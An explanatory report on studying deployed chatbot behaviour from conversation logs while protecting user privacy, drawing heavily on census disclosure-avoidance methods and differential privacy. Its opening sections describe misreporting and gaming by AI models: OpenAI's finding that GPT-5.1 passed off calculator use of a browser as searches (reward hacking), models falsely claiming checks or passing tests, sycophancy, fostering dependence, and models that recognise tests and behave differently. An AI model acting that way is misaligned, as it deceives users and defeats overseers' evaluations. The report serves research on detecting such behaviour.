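# Privacy-Preserving Methods for Studying How Deployed AI Behaves with Real Users

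## What providers want to learn from real conversations, and what can leak

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that run these services keep conversation logs, which record much of what users and models write. The logs show how a model behaves with real users, outside any test. They also contain users' diagnoses, debts, quarrels with employers and family secrets.

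Privacy-preserving analysis is a family of methods for learning about the model from the logs while exposing as little as possible about the users. Some methods strip names and numbers from the text. Others have a language model read the conversations in place of a person, add random noise to published counts, or run the analysis inside sealed hardware. Most researchers who use these methods work for the providers. They look for alignment-relevant behaviour, meaning behaviour that bears on whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

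### Why tests before release are not enough

Before releasing a model, a company tests it with evaluations (sets of prompts with a rule for grading the replies) and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behavior. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes where these tests fall short.

One weakness of tests is that they measure only failures somebody thought of beforehand. If a new model fails in a new way, no test will measure that failure until someone notices it, writes prompts that bring it out and decides how to grade the replies. Older tests also become less informative as models come to pass nearly all of them.

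The prompts are also unrepresentative, usually on purpose. Testers pick them because they are hard or because earlier models failed on them. Suppose a model flatters the user in response to 150 of 500 prompts written to invite flattery. That 30% rate is useful for comparing two models under pressure, but it gives almost no idea of the prevalence of flattery in ordinary use (the share of conversations or replies in which it occurs), which could be 3% or 0.03%.

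Another problem is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. OpenAI reports that models, in the reasoning they write before answering, sometimes discuss what a test is measuring, what an evaluator might like to see and, when they misbehave, whether they will be caught. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every test and then treat users differently. Artificial prompts make the problem worse because they tend to contain cues that real requests lack. OpenAI says many of its own evaluations avoid the problem by drawing on real traffic. It designed its replay method partly to reduce evaluation awareness, and this report gives the measured rates where it discusses that method.

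Providers still need tests, because a sample of real conversations can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case (1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095). If the failure is severe, testers have to provoke it rather than wait for it to turn up in the logs.

### The behaviours researchers look for

In one well-documented case of deception about tool use, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The company calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing what the credit was meant to reward. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

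A model might flatter a user, which researchers call sycophancy, by saying the user's business plan is ready for investors when its costs exceed its revenue. It might foster dependence by suggesting that a lonely user who mentions a dinner invitation stay in and talk with it instead. It might also falsely report finished work, as when a programmer asks it to repair some code and run the tests, and it says every test passed without having run any.

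These behaviours differ in how much private information an analyst must see to detect them. To catch deception about a tool or a false report of finished work, an analyst compares the model's reply with the record of what its tools did, and can often ignore what the user was talking about. Flattery is harder to study without seeing private details, because an analyst can't judge praise for a business plan, for example, without reading the plan. Dependence is probably the worst case, because it may show only over weeks. An analyst then has to link many of one person's conversations, and a linked history identifies that person far more easily than a single conversation does.

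### Discovering a behaviour and counting it

Researchers may want to measure how often a known behaviour occurs, or to find behaviours in the logs that nobody has named yet. To measure a rate, they define the behaviour, draw a sample of conversations and apply the same test to each one. They cannot define an unnamed behaviour in advance, so they need a large and varied set of conversations and some way of noticing what is odd in it. OpenAI did both in its 2026 study, measuring rates for 20 categories of undesired behaviour and separately running an open-ended automated search for misbehaviour outside those categories.

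A count misses whatever its definition leaves out. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and shows analysts a description of each group. Anthropic compared these groups with the output of its existing classifiers, which are programs that flag conversations breaking its rules, and found that the classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when the user had asked for a translation. Analysts also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation in that network broke the rules, so a count of rule-breaking conversations would have included none of them. Both examples concern misuse by users, but a count can miss misconduct by the model for the same reason.

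Discovery produces written descriptions of groups of conversations, and these can reveal private information, which a percentage alone seldom does. Tools like Clio therefore suppress any group below a minimum size. But a new misbehaviour is likely to be rare at first, so the rule that protects unusual users can also hide the behaviour the researcher hoped to find.

### One conversation, from storage to publication

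Dana, an invented user, is an engineer at the only ferry company in a small port town. She tells a chatbot that she has an inherited muscle disease that perhaps forty people in her country have, and asks whether she must tell the company before her next medical examination. The chatbot replies that it has checked the current maritime rules and that she doesn't have to, but its tool record shows no searches.

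This is valuable to a researcher studying deception only because of the mismatch between the claimed check and the empty tool record. The researcher has no use for the disease or the employer, but they appear in the same few lines of text.

At the storage stage, the provider's own staff could learn everything, since the log may still lead back to an account. On its help page about consumer data, OpenAI says it limits access to authorised personnel and service providers, who may view chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user or fix a fault, handle legal matters, or improve the models unless the user has opted out. The company logs every access. When a user clears a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security needs and for chats it has already de-identified and detached from the account. So if Dana clears her chat after it has been de-identified,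 a copy without her name may remain. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply may release the entire conversation for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

If people then analyze the conversations, contractors may read Dana's text with her username removed. If a system like Clio does it, a language model reads the text and the analyst sees only a description of the group that contains her conversation. Some employees may still be able to trace that group back to her account. Anthropic lets its Trust and Safety team, which enforces the rules of use, do this when a group looks suspicious. Researchers outside the company usually see less than its staff. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do, because the data is private. What an outsider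 could learn about Dana depends on the kind of access the company gives. A file of transcripts with the names removed would still mention the ferry company and the disease, whereas a service that returns only checked statistics should reveal neither.

The public sees the published result. Suppose the provider reports that 4,200 conversations concerned employees asking whether to reveal a health condition at work, and that in 2% of them the model claimed to have run a search when it had not. Dana's conversation is included in that count, but nobody can identify her from it. If the report had described a group as "ferry staff with an inherited muscle disease", many people in her town could have recognized her.

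Protecting the raw data and protecting the published results are therefore separate jobs. Encryption, access rules, deletion and sealed hardware keep people away from the logs, but they don't stop a carelessly prepared table from revealing private information. Minimum group sizes and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, protect what is published but don't stop an intruder from reading the database. Raw data has also been leaked and demanded in court, which careful publication could not have prevented. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported a leak of more than 50 images from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the newspaper demanded 20 million private conversations from the company.

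### Kinds of disclosure and threat models

One kind of disclosure that statisticians distinguish is identity disclosure, which means linking a record or a published result to a particular person. A former colleague of Dana's who reads the transcript with her name removed will recognise the employer and the disease, and know that the conversation is hers. So de-identified data, from which someone has removed account links and the identifiers they recognised, is not necessarily anonymous.

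Attribute disclosure means learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person from a published result, and it does not require finding that person's record. Suppose a table shows that all twelve conversations about sick leave from Dana's town came from people with a muscle disease. A neighbour who knows that Dana asked a chatbot about sick leave can then tell that she has the disease. The same would be true with twelve hundred conversations if they all came from people with the disease.

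Small-group disclosure occurs when a result covers so few people that it effectively describes them. If a published group contains two ferry workers with the same disease, each can subtract herself and learn about the other. Providers usually guard against this by setting a minimum cluster size and not publishing groups with fewer conversations or users. As the table about sick leave shows, a minimum size does not prevent attribute disclosure when everyone in a large group shares the sensitive fact.

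How serious a leak is depends on who sees the data. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and analysts judge a protection against it. Dana's manager has only the published report but knows where she works, has noticed that she tires easily and has a motive to find out more. Removing her name from the text doesn't protect her from someone who already knows it. A contractor on another continent sees the whole conversation but has probably never heard of her. An engineer at the provider may be able to look up her account. An attacker might also add made-up conversations to the data to try to make the analysis reveal hers. A claim that a system "preserves privacy" means little unless its makers specify which of these people it is meant to protect against.

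### Human reading as the baseline

The oldest way to find out what a model did in a conversation is to have somebody read it. Providers still do this on a large scale, as became widely known on 14 September 2026, when 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). Drawing on leaked internal documents, the article reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with whole conversations attached. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT replies. One purpose is to make the model less sycophantic. Lawsuits allege that flattery by an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to several suicides.

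The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered about the user, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first passes conversations through Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Such software might well miss details like Dana's disease and her small employer. Cox saw multiple real prompts, including some in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, but quoted none of them to protect sources. The report shows that private details reach reviewers, but not how often.

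*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after publication. Whether a help page gives users enough notice is disputed. Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Constantin also cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On that reading, OpenAI must still inform users even if it removes names from their chats before contractors see them.

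Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who switch on the relevant setting, and says that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. A year earlier, contractors reviewing chats for Meta had reported seeing phone numbers, email addresses and selfies (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*).

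Human reviewers can tell warmth from flattery and notice something strange without being told to look for it, so human reading can be used both to discover behaviors and to count them. Project Lily is poorly suited to counting, however, because its reviewers rate newly generated replies to improve the model. Those ratings don't show how often the deployed model misbehaved with the people who wrote the prompts. A proper count would need a random sample of the original replies, and even that would exclude users who opt out of model improvement and, by default, customers on business plans.

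A large enough team could read users' conversations by hand, but this would expose private conversations to strangers. If each reader got through 100 conversations a day, a team of 300 could read the 1.3 million in OpenAI's 2026 study in about nine weeks. One person would need more than 50 years.

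## How statistical agencies limit disclosure

For more than half a century, census offices have faced the problem that chatbot providers face now. A census office collects answers from everyone in a country, must by law keep them confidential, and then publishes tables detailed enough to draw voting districts and allocate public money. Agencies call their methods for protecting confidentiality in published data disclosure avoidance, or statistical disclosure limitation. A census record is a short row of codes, far simpler than a conversation, so it is easier to see where a protection fails.

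### Minimum counts, suppression and rounding

The simplest rule is a minimum cell count. The agency chooses a threshold, say five people, and leaves blank any table cell that counts fewer, which statisticians call suppression. A minimum cluster size applies the same rule to groups of conversations. Tables of monetary amounts, such as revenue, need an extra rule, because a cell can cover twenty firms and still reveal one firm's revenue if that firm earns nearly all of the total. The agency therefore also withholds a cell if one firm could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate a rival's too closely.

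Hiding counts below a threshold is not enough if the table also gives row and column totals, because readers can recover a hidden count by subtraction. Suppose a chatbot provider counts the users in three invented towns who asked about sick leave, by the reason they gave. Dana, the ferry engineer, lives in Harbour, one of the three towns.

| Town | Injury | Depression | Muscle disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
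| Harbour | 14 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Hillside | 22 | 17 | 6 | 45 |
| Lakeside | 31 | 12 | 8 | 51 |
| Total | 67 | 38 | 16 | 121 |

With a threshold of five, the provider withholds the 2. Any reader can recover it by subtracting the other counts from the total, either for Harbour (25 − 14 − 9 = 2) or for muscle disease (16 − 6 − 8 = 2).

The provider therefore has to withhold some harmless cells too, until no row or column has only one gap. This is complementary suppression. Here the provider can protect the cell by withholding three others that form a rectangle with it. There are four such rectangles, and this is the one that hides the fewest other people:

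| Town | Injury | Depression | Muscle disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 14 | withheld | withheld | 25 |
| Hillside | 22 | 17 | 6 | 45 |
| Lakeside | 31 | withheld | withheld | 51 |
| Total | 67 | 38 | 16 | 121 |

A reader can still work out a range for the withheld values. If x is the number of Harbour users with a muscle disease, the other three withheld cells must hold 11 − x, 10 − x and 10 + x. None of them can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 10. That range is probably wide enough, but the table loses a lot of information. To hide two people, the provider has withheld four of the nine cells, which cover 31 of the 121 users, and anyone comparing depression across the towns now has only one figure to work with.

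The protection is also fragile. If a nurse in Lakeside knows that eight people there have a muscle disease, she can work out Harbour's 2 and every other suppressed value. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, point out that knowing one such cell can undo an arbitrarily large part of a suppression pattern. That one value may become available years later, for instance when another body publishes an overlapping table that suppresses different cells.

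Agencies can also coarsen a table, publishing every cell but in less detail. They merge categories, replace ages with age bands or round the counts. In random rounding to multiples of five, a count of 2 becomes 0 with probability 3/5 and 5 with probability 2/5, so the rounded count still averages 2. A published 5 could represent any true count from 1 to 9. Cells rounded separately may no longer add up to their published total, so some agencies use controlled rounding, which rounds all the cells together so that the sums stay consistent.

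Record swapping changes the data before anyone makes a table. The US Census Bureau used it for the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010. Staff paired households in different neighbourhoods that matched on a few traits, such as size, and swapped their locations in the file. Tables made from the swapped file have no gaps, and their totals add up. An attacker who finds a street's only Korean family in these tables cannot be certain that the family lives there.

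Swapping depends on secrecy. An attacker who knew the details could start to undo the swaps, so the Bureau never published the swapping rate. Without that rate, researchers couldn't calculate how much error the swaps had added to their results, and most ignored the error.

### Subtracting one safe table from another

An agency can reveal information about a person by publishing two tables that would each be safe alone. Suppose the provider reports that 212 users in Harbour asked whether to disclose a health condition at work, and that 31 of them had a chronic illness. A later report covers the same users except shipping employees, and gives the figures as 211 and 30. All four numbers are above any reasonable threshold. Dana's manager subtracts the later figures from the earlier ones and learns that the only shipping employee in the data has a chronic illness.

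Statisticians use the term differencing for subtracting one published table from another to learn about the people counted in only one of them. It works on any two overlapping groups, such as a town and a postal district that differ by one house, or the same group before and after one user deletes an account. An agency that publishes a hundred tables has 4,950 pairs to check, and an attacker can combine more than two tables. The agency can check a new table against those it has already published, but not against tables that other organisations have yet to publish.

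### What counts as a disclosure

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition that covers all of these cases. Under his definition, a disclosure has taken place if publishing a statistic lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it, even if they remain uncertain.

The definition is so strict that no useful publication can meet it. If Dana's former manager remembers that she earned exactly 5% less than the average ferry engineer, publishing that average reveals her pay to the manager, even if she never answered the survey. Dalenius recognized this problem himself and remarked that eliminating disclosure might require eliminating statistics. In 2006, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that for any useful release, some piece of outside knowledge would turn it into a disclosure about someone.

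In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, took hospital records with the names removed and matched them to the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, by date of birth, sex and postcode. She found the medical record of the state's governor, William Weld. In 1998 she and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity as a defence. A file is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of such traits with at least k − 1 others. To reach k = 10, an agency might replace birth dates with birth years and merge postcodes until every record matches at least nine others on these traits.

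K-anonymity stops an attacker from picking out one record, but it places no condition on the sensitive column. Like a minimum group size, it fails when everyone in the group has the same disease. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described this failure in 2006 and proposed l-diversity, which requires each group to contain several different values in that column. This protection weakens if the attacker can rule out some of those values. Separate releases can also undermine each other. Suppose one hospital's file places a patient in a group whose members have asthma, lupus or gout, and another's places the same patient in a group whose members have lupus, anaemia or migraine. Both groups are diverse, but an attacker who knows that the patient went to both hospitals for the same illness can conclude that it is lupus.

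If some risk always remains, the agency has to decide how much to accept. In 2001, George Duncan, Sallie Keller-McNulty and Lynne Stokes proposed the risk-utility map to help agencies make that decision. The analyst takes a method with an adjustable setting, such as the base for rounding, and plots a point for each setting, with disclosure risk on the vertical axis and the usefulness of the data on the horizontal axis. Rounding to multiples of 3 gives more useful data but a higher risk than rounding to multiples of 50, so its point is higher and further right. The agency draws a horizontal line at the highest risk it will tolerate and picks the rightmost point below it. A second method is better if it gives more useful data at the same risk.

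A risk-utility map is only as good as its measures of risk and utility. To measure them, the analyst has to assume a particular attacker and a particular use of the data. Suppression looks much safer on the map if the analyst assumes that the attacker sees one table rather than every table the agency has ever issued.

### Rebuilding a database from its tables

An attacker who combines published statistics can recover every person's record, even when each statistic covers at least two people. Take a block with three residents, two women and a man. The published average age is 40, the median is 36 and the women's average is 30. The three ages must add up to 120 and the women's to 60, so the man is 60. The median of 36 must then be one woman's age, which makes the other woman 24.

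Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that this is a general problem and that small errors in the answers don't prevent it. They imagined a database holding one secret yes or no for each of n people. An attacker may ask how many people in any chosen set have a yes, and the database gives an answer off by at most E.

Suppose the attacker asks for the total for every possible set of people, then searches for any list of n guesses that fits all the answers to within E. The search will succeed because the true list fits. For any set, the guessed and true totals are both within E of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2E. The set of people wrongly marked yes has a true total of zero and a guessed total equal to its size, so it has at most 2E members. The same reasoning limits the people wrongly marked no to 2E, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and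 errors of up to 10, at least 96% of the guesses are correct.

Nobody can ask about every set of people, since 1,000 people form 2^1000 sets. Dinur and Nissim's more practical result is that only roughly n(log n)² random questions about n people are enough for an ordinary optimisation program to find the list, if the errors are much smaller than √n. For a million people √n is 1,000, so an agency that answers millions of questions about them, each to within a few dozen, has in effect published the database. To prevent this, it has to add more error or answer fewer questions.

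By its own count, the US Census Bureau published at least 7.7 billion statistics from the 2010 census about 309 million people, or about 25 per person. Its staff treated the tables as a system of equations and solved for a record of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. According to *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the redistricting data, the Bureau concluded that swapping was unacceptably vulnerable.

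John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave the figures in a 2021 court declaration. The rebuilt records matched the confidential ones exactly on all five items for 46% of the population, and for 71% if an age could be off by one year. The rebuilt records had no names, so the staff linked them to commercial lists of names, addresses, ages and sexes. They attached the correct names to the records of 52 million people, or 17% of the population. With a name-and-address list as accurate as the census, the number rose to 179 million, or 58%.

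Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial with no control group, because it did not measure how often guesses would match real people by chance. A city block with several hundred residents has someone of almost every combination of age and sex, so a made-up person will often match a real one. In a 2022 simulation, they drew ages and sexes at random and assigned everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity. They estimated that such guesses would match on all the items about 41% of the time, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

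The critics were right that the headline rate proves little. But their guessing method can never find a person whose race differs from that of most neighbours, and such people have the most to lose from disclosure. Abowd and colleagues addressed this point in a fuller analysis in 2023. They reported that an attacker using only the published tables could verify that every record was correct in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. Within those blocks, the attacker could infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million people who differed from the local majority, with 95% accuracy, which chance doesn't explain.

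It is less clear how much harm would follow. Some critics think a census attacker would gain little, because data brokers already sell guesses about people's race. That argument doesn't apply to Dana's secret, which data brokers don't sell.

### Differential privacy

Dwork, Nissim, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. They replaced Dalenius's requirement that nobody learn anything about Dana with the requirement that an attacker learn almost nothing more because her data was included. If a survey shows that ferry engineers are badly paid, her neighbours may infer that she is too, but they could have inferred the same if she hadn't taken part.

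To make this exact, let M be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a database into a published result. Let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one record, and let E be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

In the pure form, δ is zero, so no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. A positive δ allows a small departure from this limit. Abowd and colleagues explain in the TopDown paper that δ should be below one divided by the number of records, since otherwise a procedure that published one whole record at random could satisfy the definition.

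The formula also limits what an attacker can learn. The provider counted 84 conversations, out of 4,200 about health conditions at work, in which the model claimed to have run a search it hadn't. Suppose Dana's manager knows every other conversation in the data and thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana's is one of the 84. Seeing a count published with ε = 0.1 can raise the manager's estimate to at most 10.9%, compared with 23% for ε = 1.

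The simplest way to satisfy differential privacy is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number to the true answer. The number's distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with density proportional to e^(−|z|/b). For a count, the scale b is 1/ε. If removing one conversation changes a count from 84 to 83, the distances from any published value to those two counts differ by at most one. The value's probability density therefore differs between the two cases by at most a factor of e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

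| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise, b | 1 | 10 |
| Range of 95% of published values | 81 to 87 | 54 to 114 |
| The same range as a share of 4,200 | 1.9% to 2.1% | 1.3% to 2.7% |

The size of the noise doesn't depend on the size of the count. With ε = 0.1, an error of 30 hardly matters to a count of 50,000, makes the count of 84 rather rough, and is five times as large as a count of 6. Counts for rare behaviour and small towns are affected most, as they are under suppression.

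Composition is one of two properties of differential privacy that the older methods lack. It means that privacy losses from separate releases add up in a known way. If a provider publishes counts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour at ε = 0.1 each, the total loss is at most 2. If each conversation can count towards only one kind, the total is only 0.1, because removing a conversation changes a single count. The agency can therefore set a privacy budget and stop publishing when it runs out. Without a budget, an attacker could ask for the same count a thousand times and average the noise away. The budget also covers differencing, since subtracting two noisy tables gives a noisy answer whose privacy loss has already been counted.

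The other property is that post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee. Once the agency has added the noise, anyone may round, combine or analyse the result in any way, provided they don't go back to the original data. The agency can also publish its code and the amount of noise, though not the random numbers it drew, so researchers can account for the noise in their calculations.

Differential privacy protects one record at a time, and what counts as a record is called the privacy unit. Suppose Dana has 50 conversations in the data and the provider protects each one with ε = 0.1. The guarantee for all of Dana's conversations together is only ε = 5, so including them could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. To protect users rather than single conversations, the provider has to add more noise or limit how much data each user contributes. This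 matters more for chat logs than for a census, in which each person should appear once.

The methods above assume that someone trustworthy holds the original data and adds the noise at the end. In the local model, each person's answer gets its noise before anyone collects it. An early example is randomised response, which Stanley Warner invented in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. In one common version, you toss a coin, tell the truth if it lands heads, and otherwise toss again and say yes or no according to the second toss. This gives ε ≈ 1.1, and the interviewer never learns your true answer. But for a true count of 84 in 4,200, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 57, compared with about 1.3 for the Laplace mechanism at the same ε.

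### The 2020 US census

The Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for a web map of where people live and work. In 2017 it decided that its older methods would no longer protect a census against known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). The 2020 census became the largest and most contested test of differential privacy on official statistics.

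The first product was the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts. It counts the people in each block by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of housing. There are 2,016 combinations of these traits for each of nearly 5.9 million blocks, or about 11.9 billion cells. Since the file covers only some 330 million people, almost all of the cells are empty.

The Bureau's TopDown algorithm protects these counts in two stages. It first adds random numbers to counts for the nation, the states, the counties and so on down to the blocks, producing what the Bureau calls noisy measurements. The random numbers come from a bell-shaped distribution on whole numbers rather than a Laplace distribution, because the team found that this was markedly more accurate.

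In the raw measurements, a block may have −3 residents, and the counts for a state's counties won't add up to the state's total. So in the second stage the algorithm looks for a national table of whole, non-negative numbers that is as close as possible to the noisy one. It then does the same for the states, requiring them to add up to the national table, and continues down through counties, tracts and block groups to blocks. The result is a file of artificial person records, a form of synthetic data, from which the Bureau makes its tables.

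The Bureau added no noise to a few numbers. It published each state's total population exactly as counted, because the Constitution bases seats in the House of Representatives on it. It also left unchanged the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied prisons, dormitories and similar places. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee doesn't cover these exceptions and that they left them out of their accounting.

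The second stage also introduces a bias. Noise that averages zero doesn't bias the counts by itself, but once the algorithm forbids negative numbers, an empty cell can only move up. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, replacing every negative value with zero would add an average of half a person to each empty cell, or 500 people across a thousand empty cells. Because TopDown has to match totals from the level above, it offsets the people it adds to tiny cells by removing people from larger ones. Abowd and colleagues call controlling this bias the hardest part of the implementation and note that suppression and swapping can also produce it.

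In June 2021 the Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the file, with 17.14 for the tables of people and 2.47 for the tables of housing units. The Bureau tracked privacy loss in another unit, ρ, which is more convenient for bell-shaped noise, and the TopDown paper gives the final total as 2.63. Each value of ρ corresponds to a curve of (ε, δ) pairs. A standard formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), converts 2.63 to an ε of about 18.2 when δ is one in ten billion. The announced 19.61 is higher because the Bureau converted the two parts separately and then added them.

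Both values of ε are very large by the standards of the theory. At 19.61, the permitted factor e^ε is over 300 million, which is too large to meaningfully limit what an attacker could learn about someone. The Bureau defends its choice by pointing to how it spread the budget over many counts. Block counts received about 4% of the budget for data on people. The Bureau divided that share among several tables, but even if it had all gone to one, each block count in that table would have carried noise with a standard deviation of about three people. Small counts therefore get some real protection, but the evidence for it comes from simulated attacks, not from the overall ε.

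The large ε was partly a concession to data users. Test files from 2019 and April 2021, which used ε values of 6 and 12.2, had alarmed demographers. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard found that the April 2021 file tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas. They warned that mapmakers might be unable to draw the equal-population districts that courts require. By contrast, *Census TopDown*, which used reconstructed records from Texas, found that the noise wouldn't prevent anyone from balancing districts or detecting racially polarised voting.

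Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was dropped and states across the country drew their maps with the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

With the final settings, the errors were small for most purposes but caused problems for small places. Bureau statisticians Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata tested the algorithm on 2010 data to find how many people an area needed for the share of its largest racial or ethnic group to come within five percentage points of the official 2010 figure at least 95% of the time. The answer was 200 to 249 people for towns and similar places, and 450 to 499 for block groups. Results for smaller areas can be odd. The 2020 census gives Monowi, Nebraska, a population of two, although it is known for having a single resident. Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, warned users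 that some blocks would appear to house children without adults, and advised them to combine blocks before drawing conclusions.

Critics replied that many people need figures for these small areas. A village needs them to plan its school, for example, and a tribe may have only a few hundred members. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) calls the census the only reliable source of data for many small governments, and treats confidentiality as important but not overriding.

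The Bureau replied that small-area figures had never been exact. People go uncounted or get counted twice, staff fill in missing answers, and swapping had added errors that nobody outside could measure. In 2024, Kenny and colleagues tested part of this by comparing TopDown with swapping on the 2010 census, and found the two about equally accurate. Both methods' errors were generally no larger than those from other sources, though they could be substantial in places with few people. This undercuts the claim that differential privacy ruined the census. It also means that the Bureau got roughly its old accuracy only by accepting a very large ε.

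According to Abowd and colleagues, the Bureau's policy committee generally fixed the accuracy it needed and then looked for the smallest privacy loss that would deliver it. On Duncan's map, this means setting a threshold on the utility axis and accepting the risk that comes with it. Different users also wanted different thresholds. Mapmakers need accurate race counts for blocks, while the staff who update population estimates each year need accurate ages for counties, and spending more of the privacy-loss budget on one leaves less for the other.

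### The 2030 census

The Bureau had intended to use the method again. Its working group compared ten ways to protect the total population of each block, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping and synthetic data. According to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, the group agreed on adding noise with a formal privacy guarantee, a family of methods that includes differential privacy. The page is now marked as out of date.

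On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from all the Bureau's statistical products. The Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, along with differential privacy, so the Bureau can't go back to what it did in 2010. Random rounding is still allowed because it doesn't change the underlying records.

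The department says that noise had undermined public confidence in its figures. A spokesperson complained of "indiscriminate use of noise infusion", but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. The complaint has some merit, since it is hard to explain to a village's only resident why the official population is two. But coarsening also reduces accuracy, which affects anyone who needs a figure the agency no longer publishes. In a statement against the order on Scott Aaronson's blog, a computer scientist argues that agencies turned to noise because coarsening and suppression had failed for fine geographic and industrial detail.

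The most recent example of a census without noise is from 1980. In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report that Bureau officials described that year's redistricting file at a statistical conference in August. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Jarosz, Lee and Dick expect the 2030 file to lose detail as well. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told NPR he was "pretty sure" that most mapmakers would find such data unusable.

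Accounts of the August meeting differ on how much data the Census Bureau will withdraw. Citing attendees' notes, Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets. The Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216 26* reports that the Bureau's leaders said they are not discontinuing any products. Both may be roughly right if a product keeps its name but loses many of its tables. Researchers who need the missing detail may have to apply to secure research data centres.

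Tables with exact counts can still be safe if they are coarse enough. The danger is that political pressure for detail has not eased, while the main tool for protecting detailed tables is gone. Exact counts in many overlapping tables give an attacker the information needed for a reconstruction attack. Officials said at the August meeting that the law still forbids publishing anything that would permit such an attack.

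In September 2026 the administration also proposed dropping the census questions on race and ethnicity, NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported. It took public comments until 13 October. Jarosz and colleagues say leaked planning documents cite the ban on noise as a reason for dropping the questions. If that happens, the Bureau will have much less to protect, and the redistricting file will lack the figures on race that courts use to judge whether a map discriminates.

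The Bureau plans to release a trial data set in mid-2027 and has not said which mix of coarsening and suppression it will use. A new president could revoke the order in 2029, but the Bureau's earlier timetable called for settling all major decisions on disclosure avoidance by the end of its 2028 dress rehearsal.

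## Removing identifying details from conversations

Before people read or publish conversations, providers usually redact them. Software finds words that identify a person, then deletes them or replaces them with labels. The rest of the transcript stays the same, so a researcher can still see, for example, that a chatbot told a user it had checked maritime rules when its tool record shows no search.

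### From patterns to language models

The simplest redaction programs match patterns. An email address has an @ sign in the middle and a phone number has a predictable run of digits, so a short rule can find either. These rules are fast and easy to check, but they miss phone numbers spelled out in words and can't distinguish the name "Rose" from the flower.

In named-entity recognition, a model trained on labelled sentences uses the surrounding words to mark the names of people, places and organisations. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines this with pattern rules.

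Language models can use more of the context to mask words or rewrite whole passages. For example, a model might replace "engineer at the only ferry company in Harbour" with "someone who works in transport". This protects the person better than deleting their name, but it may also alter the exchange the researcher wants to study.

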